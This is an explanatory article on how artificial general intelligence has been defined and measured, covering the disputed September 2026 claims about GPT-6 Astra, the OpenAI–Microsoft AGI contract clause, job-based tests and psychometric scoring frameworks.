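# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether partial capabilities measure progress toward it

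## What is artificial general intelligence, and why is its arrival disputed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI with roughly the breadth and level of human intelligence. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI, as most people use the term, could do nearly any mental work a person can, including kinds it had never encountered before. OpenAI and several other companies say their goal is to build one. But researchers have never settled on a definition, and two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. People disagreed publicly in this way in September 2026 over a product called GPT-6 Astra.

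### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). According to Fried (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

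When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman sidestepped the question. He said the term no longer had any contractual force (an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had depended on it), and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes that exchange as proof that AGI is now a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently described AGI in nearly the same words on a podcast.

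Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. This is a prediction about what other people will accept as AGI, so it could come true without anyone having said what AGI is.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reproduces the post in full. The rest of the post was about the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors used to train Astra and the 400,000 "coming online next". Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town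 "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest doesn't make the claim false, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) concedes, but it is a reason to ask what evidence supports it.

Huang's claims that AGI has arrived are hard to assess because he has used several definitions. According to Fox Business, Nvidia earlier defined AGI as a system that passes professional certifications and standardized tests across many fields with top-tier scores. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Huang a different definition, whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," as Fortune (2026) reported. On an August earnings call, he dismissed the milestone as senseless and said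 AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The September post gave no definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

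The most careful reply came on 10 September from the AGI Society, a body of researchers with its own journal and annual conference on the subject. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins from the observation that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". (The Society also quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and links the line to the Stratechery interview. The published transcript does not contain it. The nearest thing there is "we're into the AGI era now".)

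The Society then tried to supply what was missing, but ran into a larger problem, because no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Many have been proposed. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 tests whether a machine can converse so well that a person cannot tell it from a human. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to originate something that its designers cannot explain. Other proposals would have a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, attend university or hold a job. The Society compared Astra's results with all of these proposals and found gaps. Astra had strong scores in mathematics, computer use and several other areas, but nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the Society could list only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from Astra's predecessors.

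It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Independent experts had not yet examined the proof when the Society wrote. The announcement is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence that Astra, the system Huang was talking about, is AGI.

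OpenAI has more than one definition of AGI. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere the company has written of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Next Web takes Brockman to have meant the second, but neither phrase appears in the remarks that reporters quoted. To argue from the charter's definition, OpenAI could have cited a score on GDPval, its benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left GDPval out. OpenAI's official launch posts also did not use the term AGI.

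The sceptics objected for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought the claim was probably wrong. He takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, and told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also did not think Astra had achieved AGI because, Johnson argued, no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Johnson asked which humans it was supposed to be smarter than, at what, and using what tools. Showing that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities would answer Walsh's objection but not Johnson's, because it would not supply a stable definition.

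### Where the term comes from

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies now arguing over it. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war written for a nanotechnology conference. American planners were preparing for what they called a revolution in military affairs, and Gubrud thought that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence would go far beyond anything they were considering. The definition fits this military setting. It covers systems that match or exceed the brain "in complexity and speed", can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase" of operations.

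Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of it, as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was putting together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives this account, which is partly Legg's own recollection, since he co-wrote that Google DeepMind paper. Under the definition in Goertzel's book, published in 2007, an AGI must have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", be able to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and be able to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created.

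The two definitions differ more than they seem to. Gubrud measures a machine against the human brain and the jobs that now need one. The definition in Goertzel's book doesn't refer to humans, and it emphasizes learning, which takes up only a few words of Gubrud's. A system that had enormous stored knowledge but could not learn anything new might do fairly well under the 1997 definition but would fail the 2007 one.

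These researchers wanted a new word mostly because the old one had become embarrassing. The 1990s were an "AI winter", a period when funding for the field and confidence in it had fallen sharply. "People thought you were a nutcase" if you even mentioned real thinking machines, Goertzel tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. "AI" also already covered any program that did one clever thing, so people who still wanted to build a thinking machine used "AGI" to name that goal.

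The older terms for AGI each had a drawback. "Human-level AI" and its variants were common; the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* uses "human-level machine intelligence" for a machine with the "general-purpose smartness" that people pride themselves on. But such terms make human ability the standard, and Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" that machines would pass as they improve. "Strong AI" has a worse problem, because it has two meanings. Some writers use it as a synonym for AGI, as Bess (2020) does in *Plan B for Strong AI*. Philosophers use it in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. That thesis would remain just as open even if a machine could do every job in the economy.

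The meaning of AGI has also drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean something far above human ability, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself. He values its speed but finds no creative spark in it.

### Breadth, level, and the software around the model

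Some of the confusion clears up with a few distinctions that the public argument tends to skip.

A narrow AI performs well on only one kind of task. The standard example is a chess engine, which will beat any grandmaster but cannot draft a letter. A general system handles many kinds of task, and the wider that range, the more general it is.

How well a system does each task is a separate question from how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate, but users could ask them for almost anything, and Agüera y Arcas argues from this breadth that AGI arrived with them. Even if one rejects that conclusion, outperforming humans at a task is different from matching their breadth, and a headline about a record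 score usually concerns only performance. Burnell and colleagues, like earlier work at Google DeepMind, require a system to be both highly capable and highly general to count as AGI.

It also matters whether a claim is about a model or a system. The model is the trained network itself. The system that people use combines the model with a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, stored notes and repeated attempts. The choice of harness can change results greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, so it is unclear which figure should count as Astra's score.

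Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system rather than the model alone. Companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may be hard to separate, and results for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then becomes more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by being given a calculator. Brockman seems comfortable with that. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that real AGI might need a model that keeps learning, whereas current models write themselves notes. Brockman replied that where the memory sits is one of the "details", and that what counts is whether the system as a whole learns and adapts. Someone who thinks AGI is a property of the network will not accept this, and test scores cannot settle the disagreement.

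Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from original scientific work to good judgment and dealing with other people. A system that could do the mental work of any ordinary office would be AGI on many definitions, but a superintelligence would also have to out-think the best physicists and out-negotiate the best diplomats. Sceptics as well as enthusiasts can easily blur the distinction. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the ten tasks Marcus has named as a test of AGI are closer to superintelligence.

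### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether AGI has arrived often disagree about how to define it, whether anyone can measure progress toward it, and whether a particular success counts as progress. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Definitions of AGI set different targets. Fridman's billion-dollar test measures what a system can earn. Walsh's standard requires it to match every human mental ability, and the one in Goertzel's book requires it to learn to solve problems nobody prepared it for. The same machine could pass one of these tests and fail another, so people who agree on every fact about it could still dispute whether it is AGI.

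Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, they might still have no way to measure how far off it was. Fridman's test is pass or fail, so an AI that built a company worth $400 million would not count as 40% of an AGI. Burnell and colleagues propose a more graded test, which compares an AI with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, but it produces ten separate scores. Anyone who wants a single figure, like the "70 to 80%" that Brockman had given earlier, must decide how much strength in one faculty makes up for weakness in another, which the scores don't determine.

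It is also unclear what a success on a test shows. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalisation" and said in the same sentence that it was not claiming AGI. Musser recalls that earlier, when programs learned to beat people at chess and then at Go, the field responded by redrawing the boundary between machine and human. Sometimes that was probably moving the goalposts. A more charitable reading is that people had assumed only a general intelligence could play chess at that level, and the chess programs proved them wrong. If so, the wins were real but were not evidence of general intelligence, and the same could be true of a win on any newer test.

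## What counts as AGI if the test is doing human jobs and tasks?

One way to define AGI is by the work it could take over. A machine qualifies if it can do what people now do for pay, regardless of how it reaches its results or whether it understands them. The best-known definition of this kind, in OpenAI's charter of April 2018, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly every word of that definition has more than one reading, so whether a given machine qualifies depends on which reading one picks.

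### The OpenAI Charter, term by term

A system might excel at everything people do at a computer, such as auditing a company, writing software and answering customers' emails, but be unable to do manual work such as washing a cup. The charter doesn't mention physical work, so readers have to decide whether it counts. The system is AGI if only computer work counts. If all work counts, the answer depends on what share of it the system can do, and there are several ways to calculate that share.

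In an invented economy of 100 workers, 40 do all their work at a computer and earn $90,000 a year each. The other 60 (nurses, cooks and builders) earn $40,000 each and spend a quarter of their hours on computer tasks such as records and orders. Unpaid housework and childcare take as many hours as another 30 full-time jobs.

| What one counts | Share the office system can do | "Most" work? |
|---|---|---|
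| Whole jobs | 40% | No |
| Wages paid for those jobs | 60% | Yes |
| Paid hours, including computer tasks within manual jobs | 55% | Yes |
| All hours, including unpaid work at home | 42% | No |

Counting whole jobs would show how many people a machine could replace outright. Weighting work by wages is closer to the phrase "economically valuable", but it counts an hour of a lawyer's time as worth several hours of a carer's. Nothing in the charter supports one measure over another, and "most" could mean much more than half.

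The result also depends on which humans the system has to outperform. Most adults can't prepare a company's accounts at all, so beating the average adult at accountancy is easy. Beating the typical accountant is harder, and beating the best one is harder still. If the office system does better than nine in ten professionals in every computer job, it passes when the standard is the typical professional but fails when the standard is the best one. The humans' tools matter too. An accountant who uses the office system might do better than the system alone, and if that is the comparison, the system may never win. "Outperform" could also refer to cost as well as quality, since many employers would accept slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price.

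"Highly autonomous" is vaguer still. Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead in *The OpenAI Mission*, their 2019 explanation of the company's new legal structure. Payroll software is automated but not autonomous, because a person has specified every step it takes. Suppose the office system can work alone for a week, but a manager has to choose its projects and approve the results. Most employees work like that, so it would be odd to disqualify a machine for it. But if the manager has to intervene twice a day to keep the system working, a person is still doing part of the job.

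The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, which may matter more than any of the points above. A thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, could together outperform humans at most work without any of them being general.

OpenAI has also described AGI in ways that would change which systems count. When it announced its 2019 deal with Microsoft, OpenAI described a system that could master more fields than any one person, each "to the world-expert level", like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. The office system might do that without being able to do physical work. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) shortened the definition to AI "with the ability to outperform humans". Read literally, that definition already covers chess engines. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but did not define the term.

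### Tests made from jobs and tasks

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in 2005, before OpenAI existed. A program passes if it can do the jobs people are paid to do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's goal of "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. This goal rules out a collection of specialized programs, which the plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter could allow.

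Nilsson plainly meant to include manual work. In a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed 22 occupations from an official job bank and asked whether machines could do them. Eight are manual, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. Three more (security guard, tour guide and shop assistant) usually require someone to be physically present. A system limited to office work could therefore do at most eleven of the jobs, or half, and that count assumes it could work as a receptionist and run a hotel.

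*What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests setting a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list of important jobs. The exams would be like the written and driving tests for a lorry licence. The essay concedes that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass them all. But it argues that a talented person with a lifetime to train for each job might pass nearly all of them, and that a machine that learned fast and never slept could do that training far sooner. The exams would then measure how well a system learns as much as what it already knows.

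The coffee test is much smaller. It comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Adams and colleagues' version, the robot must knock, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues think a ten-year-old could learn to do this in almost any home after about a week of practice.

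They call the coffee test a special case of Nilsson's, and the office system would fail it because it couldn't enter the house. Passing the test wouldn't directly show that a robot could do bookkeeping or law. The economic argument that it would still indicate general intelligence is that kitchens vary too much for programming a robot for each one to be affordable, so the only practical way to pass is to build a machine that learns, and such a machine could learn other chores too.

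That may be right, but the same reasoning failed for chess. In 1958, three researchers quoted by MIRI placed chess at "the core of human intellectual endeavor". MIRI also points out that Google's early driverless cars relied on "cheats" that an AI scientist of the 1960s might never have thought of, such as mapping nearly every road in advance. Somebody may find a similar shortcut for kitchen tasks.

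A single trick is less likely to succeed on a longer list of tasks, but engineers could still write a separate narrow program for each task and add a simple switch that picks the right one. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement." Their partial answer is to include many tasks that require learning, so that even the specialized programs would need to learn a good deal.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but the rules allow some tailoring, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges decides the outcome.

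Four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel
- write obituaries of newspaper quality without making anything up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last four would be hard for even the most able people: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

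Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. The office system, which fails the coffee test, could therefore get full marks on this one. The pass mark is very high, because a system that failed at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would score seven at most. To pass, it must match the world's best in at least one of the three. Nearly every human would fail, which supports Forrester's complaint that parts of the list are closer to superintelligence.

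The AGI Society notes that Marcus cited these criteria in reply to Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The criteria work better for a bet than for a rebuttal, because meeting eight would be strong evidence that a system is general, but a system that met only six might still be general.

In July 2024, OpenAI showed employees its own five-level scale for tracking its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. Executives reportedly told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second.

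The scale's first levels describe kinds of ability and its last describes an amount of work, and none is labelled AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI was meant to be level five, level four or an unlisted level six, and suspected that the vagueness might be deliberate. Even the top level has the charter's problems, since the office system could perhaps do all the work of an accountancy firm but not that of a roofing company.

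### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that point had come, and the resulting system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as Goldman quotes OpenAI. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy.

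The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract takes its definition almost word for word from the charter, though it refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. The definition was alarming as part of a contract because at least five of its terms were open to dispute, and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early while Microsoft stood to gain from putting it off.

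A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly kept the wording about valuable work but also required the systems to generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors. This account comes from The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes a report in The Information. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes more of the original report. The threshold was the maximum total profit to which the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, and OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" it.

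The figure makes sense as protection for an investor, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion. Under the threshold, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay its investors in full.

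In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover systems built after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue once the panel had confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI's announcement did not give the definition the panel would apply. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 27 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

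Two months later they appear to have dropped the clause. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same list of new terms. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison, a software developer who traced the clause's wording from 2019 onwards, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. Quartz (2026) concluded that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI before calculating what OpenAI owed it.

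However, neither company's announcement contains the term AGI or mentions the research methods, and Microsoft's access to those methods had depended on the panel. The announcements therefore confirm that payments no longer depend on AGI, but the end of the whole clause is a reasonable inference. The plainest confirmation from either side is Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer had any contractual force.

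### Is work a good measure?

These definitions are attractive because they concern something people can observe. People can see whether a machine can do a paralegal's job without first deciding what understanding is. Adams and colleagues, twelve researchers with quite different ideas about how to build AGI, thought human intelligence was too varied to measure completely and in detail, and they settled on Nilsson's goal as the best they could agree on.

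Governments will also have to respond to AI's effects on work. Altman's statement of principles suggests that they may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. To plan for that, a finance minister needs to know which jobs machines can do and how soon, but not how the machines work.

Profit is the easiest part of this test to observe and the least informative. A company could earn $100 billion from a single drug or a search engine that sells advertising, and neither is a general intelligence. AGI could also exist without large profits. If several companies built it at about the same time, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much profit, and a laboratory that gave its system away would make none. The reported contract avoided part of this problem by keeping the charter's wording alongside the profit figure, but it also kept all the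 charter's ambiguities.

Jobs are a better measure than profits, but the set of jobs changes. Nilsson expected many of today's jobs to disappear, as making buggy whips did. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, people stop being paid much for it and move to work that machines still do badly. If "most economically valuable work" means the work people are paid for at the time, a system could take over one occupation after another and still not meet the definition, because the work it took over would no longer count.

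Fixing the list at a particular date solves that but creates a smaller problem. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work better than they did, but a combine harvester is not AGI. Requiring high autonomy excludes a harvester with a driver, but it would not clearly exclude a fleet of driverless farm machines. A fixed list therefore still needs Nilsson's condition that the same system should be able to learn all the jobs on it.

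A machine that is able to do a job also might not be given it. A hospital may be slow to change its procedures, the law may require a human signature, and some people will want a human marriage counsellor however good the software is. Nilsson saw this. He first asked for programs that perform human jobs, then changed the test to ask only whether we have the capability to automate them. That is surely the better question, but it is harder to answer. Anyone can look up how many paralegals have jobs, whereas finding out whether a machine could replace them requires a test, and somebody has to choose the tasks, the human comparison and the pass mark.

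## What counts as AGI if the test is matching human mental abilities?

Psychologists have measured human mental abilities for more than a century, and several groups of AI researchers have drawn on that work to define AGI. Under their definitions, a machine qualifies if it can reason, remember, perceive and so on about as well as a person. Unlike a list of jobs, a list of mental abilities doesn't change when an industry automates.

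### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. All eight researchers, including Shane Legg, worked at Google DeepMind.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through a computer |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
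| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess program Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

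The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to reach that level, though it may do far better on some. Morris and colleagues made these ratings in September 2023. They judged that ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code competently but was still at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics.

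Under the grid, some arguments about whether AGI exists become arguments about which row counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived with large language models fits the Emerging row. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, and think Competent AGI best matches many other definitions.

The "Competent" level is more demanding than its name suggests, because its percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent AGI would draft contracts as well as the median person who can draft contracts, read Korean as well as the median reader of Korean, and do similarly well at most other mental work, a range of ability no human being has.

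Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a test for AGI should include or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent and still fail at some tasks.

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Their own scale has six levels: no ability (G.0), a single task such as one game (G.1), a family of similar tasks (G.2), several different kinds of task (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all human cognitive domains (G.5). They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

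The objection is fair, because Morris and colleagues themselves define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wider or narrower. The extra steps are most useful at the lower end, where they separate a Go program from a driverless car, and less useful near AGI. A system reaches G.4 when it can handle the majority of human domains, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't list the domains, so "majority" is as hard to apply as "most" in OpenAI's charter.

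### The ten abilities behind the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each. The paper scores AI systems from 0 to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI. Its 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus.

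Two of them, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, had taken a different position seven months earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Alexandr Wang, they called AGI a vague and not very useful term with "no clear finish line", because different capabilities will arrive at different times. They advised governments to watch for particular dangerous capabilities instead, such as expert-level virology. The two positions are partly compatible. *A Definition of AGI* sets a finish line, but it also lists kinds of dangerous AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic.

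The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many historical facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at jigsaw puzzles, but vocabulary scores predict puzzle performance less well. A statistical method called factor analysis finds clusters of tests whose scores correlate strongly, and psychologists interpret each cluster as an ability.

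The clusters are correlated. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on the others, and he explained this with a single underlying factor, which he called *g*. Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that one common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from accumulated knowledge. In 1993 John Carroll published a large survey of studies of mental test scores and arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, a few broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. By the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals followed this structure.

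Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from the middle layer, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided each into narrower skills. They wrote descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The rules for awarding points vary:

- **Science (2 points).** A system earns 1 point for a top mark on the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, and 2 points for top marks in at least two of these subjects.
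- **Finding patterns (4 points).** The grader uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one must work out the rule behind a grid of shapes. There are 2 points for puzzles shown as pictures and 2 for the same kind of puzzle described in words. A system in the bottom half of the human range gets nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets 1 point, and one at the 90th or above gets 2.
- **Avoiding invented facts (4 points).** The system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a factual quiz, without searching the internet.
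- **Long-term memory storage (10 points).** The grader presents a story, a face with a name or a new procedure, then tests the system in a separate session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. Internet search and other external tools are off.

These are the published results, in points out of 10:

| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
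| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Repeat a short list in reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
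| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally; draw a diagram | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are from October 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback and noticing when it changes. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as related to this skill, but adaptation is worth only one point.

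At least 12 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 came from tasks involving images or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not process. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly. Both models could fluently produce ideas from what they had learned in training, but they often invented facts and could not carry anything from one session to the next. Whether a harness that stores notes for the model would count as memory is also disputed.

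A system with some ability can still get a zero in the table. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, which test skills ranging from reading clocks to mentally folding paper. A system that scored 79% on one benchmark and passed the other four would get the same zero as a system that could not see.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. One memory task is to recall at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours, which many graduates would surely fail after a single reading. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested.

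### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, who include three of the "Levels of AGI" team, argued in March 2026 that earlier efforts, among them the AGI score, did not cover the whole of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their framework has ten faculties too, but they are mostly different ones. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements and other actions
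- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once.

For each faculty, evaluators would give the system many tasks in different formats, some easy for people and some very hard. Ideally, the tasks would be held out, so that developers could not have seen them or trained a system on the answers. A third party would audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

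If a system beats 720 of 1,000 people on the attention tasks, it is at the 72nd percentile for attention. Evaluators would report a result like this for each of ten faculties, with a margin of uncertainty, and would not add them up. Burnell and colleagues don't say which set of results would count as AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

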